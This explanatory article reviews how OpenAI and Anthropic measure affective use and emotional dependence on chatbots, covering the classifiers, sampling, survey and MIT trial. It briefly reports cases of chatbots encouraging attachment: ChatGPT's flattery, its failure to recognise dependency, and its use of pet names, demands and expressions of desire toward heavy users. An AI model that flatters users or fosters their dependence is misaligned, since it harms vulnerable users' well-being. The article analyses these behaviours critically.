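# How AI developers measure emotional reliance and affective use at scale

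## What developers mean by affective use, reliance and dependence

Affective use is the use of a chatbot for emotional or psychological needs, such as comfort or company, rather than for information or help with a task. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not design their assistants for this, but some people use them that way, and since 2025 both companies have published estimates of how often it happens. OpenAI has also estimated how many people may have grown too attached to ChatGPT. Software analyzes the conversations, and people at the companies usually see only labels, summaries or totals. This is called privacy-preserving analysis. Usage counts and user surveys provide some of the information that the labels leave out.

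Concern about emotional reliance began with voice models. In 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could listen and speak. The *GPT-4o System Card*, the model's safety document, records that some early testers used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks looked benign, but it also thought that a humanlike voice could encourage people to treat the model as a person, and that a system that remembers personal details could invite dependence. It announced that it would study emotional reliance further. In spring 2025 it published its first large results in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, a summary of two studies it ran with the MIT Media Lab.

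Reports of users in distress followed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, filed a lawsuit in California. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites the case in arguing that ChatGPT's intimacy and flattery could harm vulnerable and younger users. The same month OpenAI admitted to instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", after more than a month of giving the press stock replies, as Landymore reported for the news site Futurism. By October the company was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

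### Use, cues, reliance, dependence, harm

These terms have no settled definitions, and the same word can refer to a harmless habit in one document and to something like an illness in another.

OpenAI and Anthropic both define affective use by the user's motive. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the full report behind OpenAI's spring summary, defines it as use driven by a need to find empathy, manage a mood or express a feeling. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) has nearly the same criterion but lists a broad range of uses that meet it, including coaching, relationship advice, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. Someone who asks Claude how to patch things up with a colleague could well count as an affective user for Anthropic, but whether they would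 under OpenAI's wording is debatable.

An affective cue is a sign of emotion or attachment in a particular message or exchange, such as a pet name or a request for comfort. Phang and colleagues look for cues from both the person and the chatbot. A single cue is weak evidence of affective use.

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for emotional support or for help regulating one's feelings. It is not harmful in itself. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of conversations with companion apps, argues that affection for an AI can be meaningful to a person without undermining well-being or autonomy. Reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the rest of a person's life is usually called emotional dependence. Nguyen and colleagues call roughly the same thing overreliance, and they explain why the line is hard to draw. Research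 on AI advice has a fairly clear test: a person relies too much when they accept a wrong answer. Comfort can't be checked for correctness in that way, and a limit based on quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. So they look at the character of the reliance rather than the amount, including whether the person can disengage, whether the chatbot has displaced other people, and whether it now makes the person's important judgements.

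OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" inconsistently. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* referred to "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", which implies that healthy levels exist. Two months later, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test called simply "emotional reliance", which it defined as covering "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". The October announcement likewise gives exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations as its example of a concerning pattern. An OpenAI figure for emotional reliance is therefore closer to an estimate of possible dependence than to a count of everyone who seeks comfort.

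Problematic use is a related concept that draws on addiction research. Its signs are preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, and using the chatbot to change one's mood. It need not involve attachment to the chatbot, and the MIT trial measured it and emotional dependence with separate questionnaires.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish how a person relies on an AI from harm, meaning bad outcomes for that person, and hold that either can occur without the other. They record harm only when a bad outcome arises from the exchange or the relationship with the AI, or grows worse through it. If a user tells the chatbot about distress that began elsewhere, that doesn't count unless the exchange or relationship makes it worse.

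In an invented example, a widower talks to a chatbot every night about his wife and his day, and since he started he has been seeing his friends more often. This is affective use. His messages are full of affective cues, and he relies on the chatbot for comfort, but nothing here suggests dependence or harm. To judge whether he is dependent, it would be more useful to know how he copes on an evening when the service is down than to know that he uses it every night.

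Use can be problematic without emotional dependence. For example, a student might ask a chatbot only for homework help, but be unable to cut back despite trying, and often still be typing at three in the morning. Her use is problematic, and probably harmful if her sleep and coursework suffer, but she is not emotionally dependent because there is no affective use, cue or emotional reliance. At least one research questionnaire, the LLM-D12, allows for her case. Nguyen and colleagues note that it scores dependency on the tool for tasks separately from dependency on it as a companion.

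The third person types "I love you" as a joke after the chatbot repairs his spreadsheet, and never does it again. This is only one cue, and arguably not even that, because the glossary in Phang and colleagues requires emotion to play a meaningful part in the exchange. But one of their automated checks tests only whether the user directs affectionate or appreciative language at the chatbot, so it would probably flag his joke.

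### What each instrument observes

Developers have three main ways to find such people: they run classifiers on the text of conversations, track behaviour through usage counts, and survey people about themselves. None of these methods measures dependence directly.

The simplest measures are counts of messages sent, minutes spent and days on which a person came back. These counts can be exact and still hard to interpret. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that the product is useful, but people who have come to rely on it may also return daily. Researchers also use counts to decide whom to study. Phang and colleagues selected "power users", who on at least one day were among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode (ChatGPT's spoken-conversation feature) by messages sent. They acknowledge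 that this choice assumed a strong link between heavy use and affective use.

Surveys can measure aspects of users' lives away from the screen, such as loneliness or time with friends, which the other two instruments miss unless the user mentions them. The best surveys use a validated scale, a questionnaire whose reliability and meaning researchers have tested on earlier samples. As with surveys on any subject, the results can be skewed because people choose whether to respond, and those who do describe themselves as they see themselves.

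Here is roughly what each instrument would return for the three invented users.

| | Conversation classifier | Usage count | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widower | Yes, most nights | High | Comfort from the chatbot, more time with friends |
| Student | No, throughout | High | Loss of control, if a question covers it |
| Joker | Yes, once | Low | Nothing of note |

An analyst would worry about the widower but overlook the student if they had only the first column, and could not tell the two apart if they had only the second.

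### How a language model acts as a classifier

In this field, a classifier is usually a language model (the kind of program that produces a chatbot's replies) instructed to answer one fixed question about a message or conversation. Researchers write a prompt that contains the instructions, the question and the text to judge. The model returns one of the permitted answers, and software records it for the researchers to analyze. The activation rate is the share of messages or conversations that get a yes.

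Phang and colleagues give an example in which the question is whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and the permitted answers are yes, no and unsure. In the sample conversation, the user tells ChatGPT that it is his best friend, and ChatGPT replies "Neat!" The prompt marks only that reply for judgement and includes the earlier messages as context. The correct answer is no because the reply contains no pet name, regardless of how warm the user's message was.

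According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), Anthropic sorts affective conversations by giving a model a shuffled list of categories with written definitions and having it select all that apply. Companionship, for example, covers conversations where the user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection.

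Developers don't have to train a new program for any of this, so the method is inexpensive and quick to adapt. It also means that the wording of the question in practice defines what is measured. If a developer adds "appreciative" to a question about affectionate language, thank-yous start to count. The choice of model also matters, as Phang and colleagues concede.

Classifiers are measured by precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 conversations are real requests for comfort, and that a classifier flags 60 conversations, of which 40 are real requests. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A looser question would catch more of the ten it missed but would usually add false alarms. OpenAI describes this tradeoff in its October announcement and accepts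 some false alarms to get useful recall. When the thing sought is very rare, there are more false alarms for each real case.

Developers sometimes report a third number, the rate at which the classifier and human raters agree, which is easily confused with precision. In the example, they agree on 970 of 1,000 conversations, or 97%. But a program that always answered no would agree with the raters on 95% and have a recall of zero. Anthropic reports that Claude and human raters agreed 84.3% of the time on the type of affective conversation. That is reasonable evidence that the categories make sense to people, but it alone doesn't show how many affective conversations the classifier missed.

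### Users, conversations or messages

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that have some feature in a given period. The choice of unit can change the result more than substantial classifier error would.

In a hypothetical month, 990 of 1,000 users have 10 conversations each, none of them emotional. The other 10 users have 200 conversations each, all emotional. These 10 are 1% of users, but their 2,000 conversations are about 17% of the 11,900 total. Both percentages are correct, so a company could call emotional use rare by quoting the share of users, and a critic could dispute that by quoting the share of conversations.

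If 200 of the ordinary users each make the spreadsheet joke once, and the classifier flags all 200 conversations, the share of conversations flagged rises only from 16.8% to 18.5%. But if one flagged conversation is enough to count a person as an emotional user, the share of emotional users rises from 1% to 21%. Phang and colleagues calculate the proportion of each user's conversations that the classifier flags, a measure that one-off remarks affect less. In the invented population, the average of those proportions would be 3%.

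Real studies show gaps of this size. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversation histories donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. OpenAI's October figures for heightened emotional attachment are far lower but differ by a similar ratio, at 0.15% of the users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages.

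The right unit of analysis depends on the concept. A cue appears in a message or an exchange. Affective use can reasonably be measured per conversation, since a person may want comfort in one and a recipe in the next. Reliance and dependence describe a person over weeks or months, so a sample of separate conversations is poor data for studying them, even if the labels are accurate. Anthropic's study did not follow individual users, and the company writes that the lack of user-level and long-term data makes emotional dependency difficult to study.

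## OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT followed individual users, unlike Anthropic's study of Claude. Phang and colleagues linked conversations to internal account identifiers and tracked heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for about three months. Their main instrument was EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers. The OpenAI members of the team built it from published research and from data such as GPT-4o's safety testing results.

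### Five broad questions and twenty narrow ones

Five of the classifiers assess a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt, and dependence on the chatbot for validation or support. The other twenty check for particular affective cues, and most of them assess only one side of the conversation.

| Text the classifier judges | Cues |
|---|---|
| The user's messages (12) | Affectionate language, relief from loneliness, attributing human qualities to the chatbot, wanting it to have feelings, distress when it is unavailable, eagerness for the next conversation, fear of addiction, language unacceptable between people, preferring the chatbot to people, seeking support, sharing problems, trust in its support |
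| The assistant's messages (6) | Demands on the user, affection, expressions of desire, personal questions, pet names, claims of sentience |
| A user's message together with the reply (2) | Inquiry into personal information, relationship titles such as "girlfriend" |

Each of the twenty narrow classifiers depends on one or more of the five broad ones. The software runs a narrow classifier only if at least one of the broad classifiers it depends on returns a yes. Otherwise, it records a no for the narrow classifier.

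Suppose the software checks for "seeking support" only if it has already detected loneliness or vulnerability. It detects vulnerability in a conversation about a bereavement, so it then checks whether the user sought support. If it detects neither, as in a conversation about a tax form, it skips that check and records that the user did not seek support.

The gate cuts the number of classifications per conversation from 25 to about 12, based on the roughly 36 million classifications that Phang and colleagues report for over 3 million conversations. However, any conversation the gate wrongly stops never reaches the narrow classifiers behind it. If the gate lets through 80% of the real requests for support, and the narrow classifier catches 80% of those, overall recall is 64%.

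The gate should keep a conversation about spreadsheet formulas from reaching the narrow question about affectionate language, even if the user types "I love you" after ChatGPT repairs the spreadsheet. But it might also exclude the conversations of someone who banters fondly with ChatGPT every day and is neither lonely nor troubled, though that person is arguably attached to it.

### What the prompts would miss

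All the narrow classifiers use the same template. Under it, the model must disregard the content of any fictional story the user wants help writing, and may answer no when a message is too short to judge. The fiction rule keeps a novelist's love scene from counting as the novelist's own feelings. The rule is unclear about romantic roleplay, because a user who has spent weeks in a story as the chatbot's husband is writing fiction but may also be having something like a relationship.

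The individual questions also have gaps. One classifier targets "distress when the chatbot is unavailable or unresponsive", the closest of the twenty to a withdrawal symptom. But users can't send ChatGPT messages while it is down, so the classifier can detect this distress only if they mention it afterwards. If the widower from the earlier example was distressed during an outage but then talked about his day as usual, the classifier would return a no.

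The same prompt also lists frustration at the chatbot "failing to serve the user's purpose" as an indicator, which could cover anyone who loses patience over a wrong answer. In Phang and colleagues' chart of early results, the scales for this classifier and for seeking support both go up to 15%, while the scale for fear of addiction goes up to only 1.2%. Ordinary annoyance seems more likely than withdrawal to explain such high rates for this classifier.

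Another classifier checks whether users say they prefer the chatbot to people for talking about emotional subjects. The prompt gives the example "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends." The classifier may miss people who have stopped calling their friends but never say anything like this, and it may flag people who say it after an argument but still see their friends.

The classifier for expressions of desire is applied to the assistant's messages. In its prompt's examples, "I want to help you with your problem" counts, although it is a stock customer service phrase, while "I hope you have a great day!" is excluded as a generic pleasantry. A change in ChatGPT's phrasing could therefore raise the activation rate without any change in its users. Phang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that an engaging model may express more affection whatever the user does.

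OpenAI also built EmoClassifiersV2, a larger set of 53 classifiers. Each classifier's question comes with clarifying criteria, and researchers can add alternative wordings to improve precision. V2 has no initial screening step, so all 53 classifiers must run on every conversation. Because of the cost, the team ran V2 only on data from the four-week trial with MIT, so it can't be used to check the first set's results on ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI has published the prompts for both sets.

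### Long conversations and false alarms

The software applied each narrow question separately to every message or exchange in the trial conversations. It counted a whole conversation as a yes if any one answer was yes, which makes long conversations more prone to false positives.

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of unemotional messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n such messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for a conversation of 10 messages and 63% for one of 100. Real errors probably cluster, because a user whose phrasing is misclassified once is likely to be misclassified again, so the chance would rise more slowly with conversation length. But heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so the rule could still make heavy use look more emotional than it is.

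Phang and colleagues give a correction in an appendix. Let N be the number of judgements in a conversation, m the number of those that are yes, and K the length of a standard conversation. If N is at least K, the score becomes

Adjusted score = 1 − C(N−m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that K judgements drawn at random from the conversation include no yes, so the score is the probability that they include at least one. Conversations shorter than K keep their original score of 0 or 1.

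If a conversation has 40 judgements, one of them a yes, and K is 10, a random draw of 10 has a 30/40, or 0.75, chance of missing the yes. The adjusted score is therefore 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while the uncorrected score would be 1. With four yeses, the adjusted score would be about 0.70.

Under the assumed 1% error rate, and with K still at 10, the average false score for a 100-message conversation falls from 63% to about 10%, the same as for a 10-message conversation. The correction evens out the error across lengths but does not remove it. It lowers the scores for real cues too. If the one flagged message out of 40 is a man saying he has nobody else to talk to, his conversation also scores 0.25.

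The team sorted trial participants into ten groups by time spent, then applied the correction to their data. Overall, heavier users still triggered the classifiers more often, but the scores of the heaviest groups fell relative to the others. This leaves more doubt about the size of the result than about its direction. Phang and colleagues still report uncorrected scores in the rest of the paper unless they state otherwise, because those are simpler to interpret.

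In the main analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, the model received a whole conversation in a single query for each question, so false alarms did not accumulate message by message and the 63% figure does not apply. Length could still affect the answers, because a long transcript gives the model more material to misread and makes one telling sentence easier to overlook. Phang and colleagues do not estimate the size of either effect.

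### Voice and text

Before the main study, the team removed identifying details from 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 and ran the V1 classifiers on them. Users typed some of these conversations and held the rest in one of two voice modes. Standard Voice Mode transcribed the user's speech, passed it to a text model and read the reply aloud. Advanced Voice Mode used one model to process and produce speech directly.

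Most classifiers activated between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Rates also varied greatly by cue, with chart scales running up to 24% for personal questions from the assistant, 6% for pet names and only 0.5% for claims of sentience. On average, the classifiers activated slightly more often in Standard Voice Mode than in Advanced Voice Mode, which counts somewhat against the idea that a more humanlike voice draws out more emotion. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have been used to the newer Advanced mode.

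These users chose whether to speak or type, and someone who wants company has more reason to speak than someone who needs a formula to paste into a spreadsheet. More emotional conversations among voice users therefore don't show that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

Voice users did not show more emotional cues in the MIT trial, which assigned modes at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the same V1 classifiers on the trial conversations, averaged the results over messages, and found the most emotional cues in text. Phang and colleagues counted by conversation instead and also found no clear evidence that voice users showed more affective cues. They infer that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

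This is probably most of the explanation. Voice could still have an effect of its own in ordinary use, since the trial assigned most participants topics and gave its voices special personalities.

The counting method may also have contributed to the gap. Phang and colleagues mention the single-query method only for the main platform analysis and do not say which method they used for the 398,707 conversations. If one flagged message was enough to flag a conversation, voice conversations may have had more chances of a false alarm, because people speaking aloud often split a request over several turns. But this could hardly explain the whole gap, because at low error rates a tenfold difference would require voice conversations to have roughly ten times as many messages.

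### The heaviest voice users

Starting in the last quarter of 2024, the main study compared two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 users on any day joined the power user group and stayed in it until the study ended. The control group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. OpenAI excluded people who had reported being under 18. The classifiers worked from text transcripts of the spoken conversations, so they could not detect distress conveyed only by tone of voice.

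Published descriptions of the study's size differ. In its summary, OpenAI refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which probably means the 36 million classifications. A reader who took these for conversations would overestimate the sample more than tenfold. The abstract of Phang and colleagues' paper gives over 4 million conversations, both in the copy on OpenAI's website and on the MIT Media Lab's site, but the body of the paper gives over 3 million.

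Power users had higher activation rates than controls on every classifier. For some cues the rate was more than twice as high, and Phang and colleagues name three, in which the assistant uses pet names, makes demands or expresses desire. Perhaps heavy users bring out this behaviour in ChatGPT, or perhaps people who happen to get it come back more. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

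The team then examined the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they ranked these users by the proportion of their conversations that it flagged. Most classifiers flagged less than 1% of conversations for most users. They flagged conversations regularly only among the tenth of users with the highest rates, and for a small number of people they flagged more than half.

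Random error could not produce this pattern. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of conversations at random, someone with 200 conversations would have about two false alarms, and nobody with that many conversations would come near 50%. But a consistent misreading could produce it. A user who ends every conversation with warm thanks may be flagged for affectionate language nearly every time the gate allows that question. The ranking is good evidence that a minority of heavy users talk to ChatGPT in a persistently different way, but weaker evidence of why.

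Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of affective use. Their ranking gives a rate for each person, so calculating shares of all emotional conversations would also require the number of conversations each person had. The conclusion probably still holds, because if everyone had the same number of conversations, a user with 50% of them flagged would have at least 50 times as many flagged conversations as a user with less than 1% flagged.

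Each classifier ranks users separately, so the last tenth can't be treated as a single group of dependent people. A person near the top for seeking support could be near the bottom for pet names. The last tenth also comes from an already extreme group, so its size can't be used to estimate how many such people there are among all ChatGPT users. Users who had written custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond to them, had much the same spread of rates as those who had not, so the last tenth doesn't seem to be simply the people who set ChatGPT up as a companion.

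OpenAI's summary describes emotional engagement as "rare in real-world usage". The sample supports that claim because it overrepresents voice users, who showed more cues than text users, so rates across all of ChatGPT should be lower than in this study. The classifiers' unknown recall weakens the claim, because emotional conversations stopped at the gate would be counted as unemotional.

Whether emotional cues are rare also depends on which cue is counted. Phang and colleagues took the roughly 400 power users who answered OpenAI's pop-up survey and met the English requirement, and grouped them by whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. The classifier for personal questions from the chatbot fired in at least a quarter of conversations on average in every group, including users who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend. It is debatable whether such questions amount to emotional engagement.

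### Trends for individual users

The team also checked whether emotional use grew over time. For each user and each classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that the classifier flagged, then fitted a straight line through the daily figures to see whether the share rose. They limited this analysis to users with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the power users.

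Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group rose. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rises came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in the users' lives.

The result is some evidence against the fear that heavy users generally become more emotional in their use of ChatGPT over time, but it is weakened because people entered the cohort on a day of exceptional use. Someone might talk to ChatGPT for hours during a terrible week, enter the study, and then recover. Their emotional use would fall during the study even if it had been climbing for months before. Phang and colleagues note that they began assessing people only after their use was already heavy, and that this may bias the behaviour they observed.

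The slope also doesn't reflect how many conversations a user has. If a woman has one conversation a day about her divorce in October and fifteen a day in December, and the classifier flags all of them, her rate is 100% throughout and her slope is zero.

### People outside the sample

Choosing people by how many voice messages they sent was a practical way to find heavy users, but it missed several kinds of people who matter for a study of emotional reliance. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so the top 1,000 voice users on a given day are very unusual. The widower might have one long conversation every evening and never rank among them. Someone who became attached to ChatGPT entirely through typing could not be in either group, and the trial gives no reason to think that typed conversations are less emotional.

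People can also use voice heavily for unemotional reasons. Someone who practises spoken Spanish for three hours a day could easily become a power user. If many power users were like this, the group's average would understate how emotional the others are.

The classifiers ran only on English conversations, and the closer analysis of power users also excluded anyone with 80% or less of their conversations in English. Phang and colleagues write that this second step reduced the group significantly. A nurse in London, for example, might use English for work questions and Tagalog to talk about missing her mother. The closer analysis would either exclude her or, if more than 80% of her conversations were in English, include her as someone who only asks work questions. The results don't indicate how common such cases are.

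### How accurate are the labels?

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against what they describe as a small set of internal conversation examples, but they do not report the number of examples or the precision and recall for each cue. They present the output as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as a precise account of individual conversations. This is reasonable for comparing two groups if the classifiers make similar errors in both, but less adequate for supporting an absolute claim such as "rare".

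Phang and colleagues also used the survey to support the classifiers. Among the roughly 400 users with both survey answers and conversation data, they found pet names in 11.2% of the conversations of people who strongly agreed that ChatGPT was a friend, compared with 0.8% for those who strongly disagreed. Meaningless labels would not correlate with people's own answers in this way. But a classifier can produce this correlation and still miss half the real cases, as long as it misses them at about the same rate in every group.

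A fuller check would compare the labels with human judgements and publish the errors. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, did this for a different classifier, which sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing. The researchers labelled about 50 conversations per country by hand. Recall for "expressing" was high, but precision was lower because some conversations that people had labelled as questions or tasks contained enough self-disclosure to be classified as "expressing". Some of OpenAI's classifiers could well have the same weakness, since people often mention a personal problem while asking for practical help. If so, the activation rates for cues such as sharing problems would overstate affective use.

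Human labels are an imperfect standard too. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) analyzed texts that several people had each labelled using 28 emotion categories, and the annotators all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the texts. A yes-or-no question should produce more agreement than a choice among 28 options, but annotators may still disagree most about the cues of most interest here. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) relabelled dialogues from four datasets and found that annotators agreed less on the less common emotions. To get a trustworthy error rate for a cue such as fear of addiction, OpenAI would need many examples and several annotators for each.

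### What the privacy design prevents

In the main study, OpenAI's researchers saw only the classifiers' labels and did not store the conversations. They chose the power users by daily message counts alone. They used account identifiers to follow people over time and to connect power users' survey answers with their labels, but did not link the answers or labels to any other account information. They analyzed the control users' survey answers only in aggregate.

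These protections matter because the conversations may have included accounts of abuse, illness or suicidal thoughts, and the users had not volunteered for a study as the trial participants had. Phang and colleagues accept that the design limits what they can learn and restricts some kinds of quantitative analysis.

The team therefore could not read a sample of flagged conversations and count the real cases, which is the most direct way to estimate precision on this data. Estimating recall would be harder still, since it would mean reading many unflagged conversations to find the few that the classifiers missed. The small internal validation set cannot fully replace either check, because its examples may be clearer or more emotional than typical voice conversations.

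Because the study kept only the original labels, the team could not later apply an improved question about distress to the same conversations. If a user's conversations are flagged more often over three months, the labels also don't show whether that person has lost a job, fallen in love with the chatbot or started using it to rehearse for a play.

OpenAI could have reduced these problems by asking some users to let people read their conversations, although those who agreed might differ from those who refused. The trial participants gave informed consent to individual-level analysis, but they were paid volunteers using specially created accounts. Outside researchers can run the published prompts on conversations that other people have agreed to share, but they cannot check the labels on the 3 million conversations in OpenAI's study.

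## OpenAI's user survey and the four-week trial with MIT

OpenAI's researchers could not read the conversations that their classifiers labelled, so they also asked people directly. In mid-November 2024, they showed a pop-up survey to the voice users whose conversations they were classifying. In a separate experiment with the MIT Media Lab, paid volunteers used ChatGPT for four weeks and filled in questionnaires about their lives. People misjudge and misreport themselves, but mostly for different reasons than classifiers make errors, so agreement between people's answers and the classifiers' labels would make both more credible.

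### The pop-up survey

The survey had 11 multiple-choice questions. Ten consisted of a statement, such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", with five possible answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The last was about how the person's desire to interact with others had changed with ChatGPT use. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the control group. All the respondents already used Advanced Voice Mode, whereas national surveys of chatbot use sample the public.

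The pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so people who used only the mobile app never saw it. OpenAI at first offered Advanced Voice Mode only on mobile devices, so most respondents were probably people who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and also opened it in a browser. If people who use the website tend to want ChatGPT for work, the survey understates emotional use. But people who feel warmly towards ChatGPT may be more willing to answer questions about it, which could bias the results the other way.

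The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than face-to-face interaction, though only a minority of either group held these views. Power users also reported slightly more distress at changes in its voice or personality. Both groups said ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations, power users marginally more so. But control users reported relying on it slightly more for casual conversation, which is surprising if heavy voice users are mostly people looking for company.

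The classifiers had shown a wider gap between the groups. This may be partly because the survey questions were about ChatGPT in general, including typed conversations, while the team ran the classifiers only on conversations in Advanced Voice Mode.

The team also converted the answers to numbers from −2 to 2 and compared the averages, which can hide a small group with strong feelings. If 100 people all answer "Disagree" to the friendship statement, the average is −1. It is also −1 if 75 strongly disagree and 25 strongly agree. Phang and colleagues break down the answers in more detail in an appendix.

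### What the friendship question can show

Answers to the friendship question show how people think of ChatGPT, and a developer could repeat the question after each new model to see whether more people agree. But the answers are a poor guide to dependence. The widower from the earlier example might well call ChatGPT a friend even though he has been seeing his human friends more often, while the student who can't stop using it for homework probably wouldn't.

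OpenAI wanted to learn whether users saw ChatGPT as more of a tool or a companion, and it consulted the MIT researchers on the questions. A validated dependence scale would have needed questions about features of dependence, such as failed attempts to cut back or neglect of other people. The team would then have had to show that people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, and that the same person gets a similar score a week later. They would also have needed evidence from outside the questionnaire, perhaps from clinical interviews, that high scorers are more dependent.

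The question about wanting to interact with others comes closest to measuring a consequence of dependence. However, respondents must judge how ChatGPT has changed them, and they cannot know how sociable they would have been without it.

### Do the answers match the labels?

Because of the English-language requirement, Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with classifier labels for about 400 power users, fewer than a quarter of those who responded. The broad classifiers flagged more conversations from people who considered ChatGPT a friend. So did narrow ones, such as those for affectionate language, attributing human qualities to the chatbot and seeking support. The pet-name rates given earlier, 11.2% and 0.8%, differ by a factor of 14.

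A ratio like that could depend on very few people. The 400 users were spread over five answers, and most respondents did not consider ChatGPT a friend. Suppose 30 of the 400 strongly agreed. If ChatGPT used pet names in every conversation with three of them, and in 1.3% of conversations with the other 27, the average would be 11.2%. ChatGPT would then use pet names with most people who strongly agreed almost as rarely as with those who strongly disagreed.

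The matches on different cues are also not independent. The narrow classifiers run only on conversations that pass the broad ones, so a person whose conversations often pass has more chances to be counted for every narrow cue. Matches between survey answers and labels on ten cues are therefore weaker support than ten independent confirmations would be.

The trial with MIT allows a harder test of the labels because its participants answered established questionnaires. Those who reported more loneliness at the start had more affective cues in their conversations, and those with more social contact had fewer. But Phang and colleagues did not find a similar pattern for early scores on emotional dependence or problematic use. This is a serious weakness if a developer wants to use the labels to find dependent people. Someone who can't stop using a chatbot may never mention it, while lonely people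 often talk about being lonely.

Some evidence points the other way. The heaviest users in the trial, who triggered the classifiers more often, also reported increased dependence by the end. And the early dependence scores came after only a week, when many participants may have had little dependence to report. If nearly everyone scored close to the minimum, there was little variation in the scores for the labels to match.

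### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, a service that supplies study participants, and 981 completed the trial. Each participant received a new ChatGPT account and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers paid $100 to those who finished. They had run a pilot with about 100 people and then registered their research questions before the trial began.

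The team randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of task. One version was text only. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode, with either an engaging personality or a more distant, professional one. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory". Others received a practical one, such as "Help me learn how to save money and budget effectively". The rest chose what to talk about.

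About 109 people in each condition finished the trial. The contrast between voice and text was weaker than the design suggests, because participants in the voice conditions could still type. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT by voice, so some of what they reported may reflect its novelty.

Participants rated their mood after each day's session, answered weekly questionnaires, and completed a longer questionnaire at the end. The main outcomes came from four scales, each scored by averaging the answers to its questions.

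| Scale | Outcome | Possible scores | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| LSNS-6, the Lubben Social Network Scale | Socialization with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | End of week one |
| PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Problematic use | 1 to 5 | End of week one |

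A high score is good on the Lubben scale and bad on the other three. People taking the ULS-8 rate how often they feel the way described in statements such as "I lack companionship". A typical Lubben question is how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month. The Lubben scale counts people, so it would register a man losing touch with two friends more readily than a man who still sees them but enjoys it less.

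The Affective Dependence Scale covers intense longing for a partner, loss of autonomy and self-deception. These ideas come from research on relationships between people, so earlier evidence that the scale works may not fully apply to chatbots. For example, someone dependent on a partner may fear being left, which is a less natural worry about an app. The PCUS has the advantage of being designed for ChatGPT, although its developers described their validation as preliminary.

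Phang and colleagues report average scores and changes in them, but give no cut-off above which a person counts as dependent. The trial therefore doesn't measure how common dependence was, even among its participants.

### The effect of voice and topic

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, except for the condition they were assigned. If people with the engaging voice had ended up lonelier than people with text, the voice would have been the likely cause. The trial randomly assigned only the version of ChatGPT and the task, so only comparisons between versions or between tasks support this kind of conclusion about cause.

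The results the team published in March 2025 seemed to favour voice, but Phang and colleagues summarise them confusingly. They write both that voice users had better outcomes than text users "when controlling for usage duration" and that the difference "largely goes away when taking usage duration into account".

Controlling for usage is a problem because how long people use ChatGPT may depend on the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but leads lonely people to use ChatGPT for an hour instead of the ten minutes they would spend with text. An analyst comparing only ten-minute users would find many lonely people in the text group and few in the voice group. Voice would appear to reduce loneliness, although it had only made lonely people stay longer.

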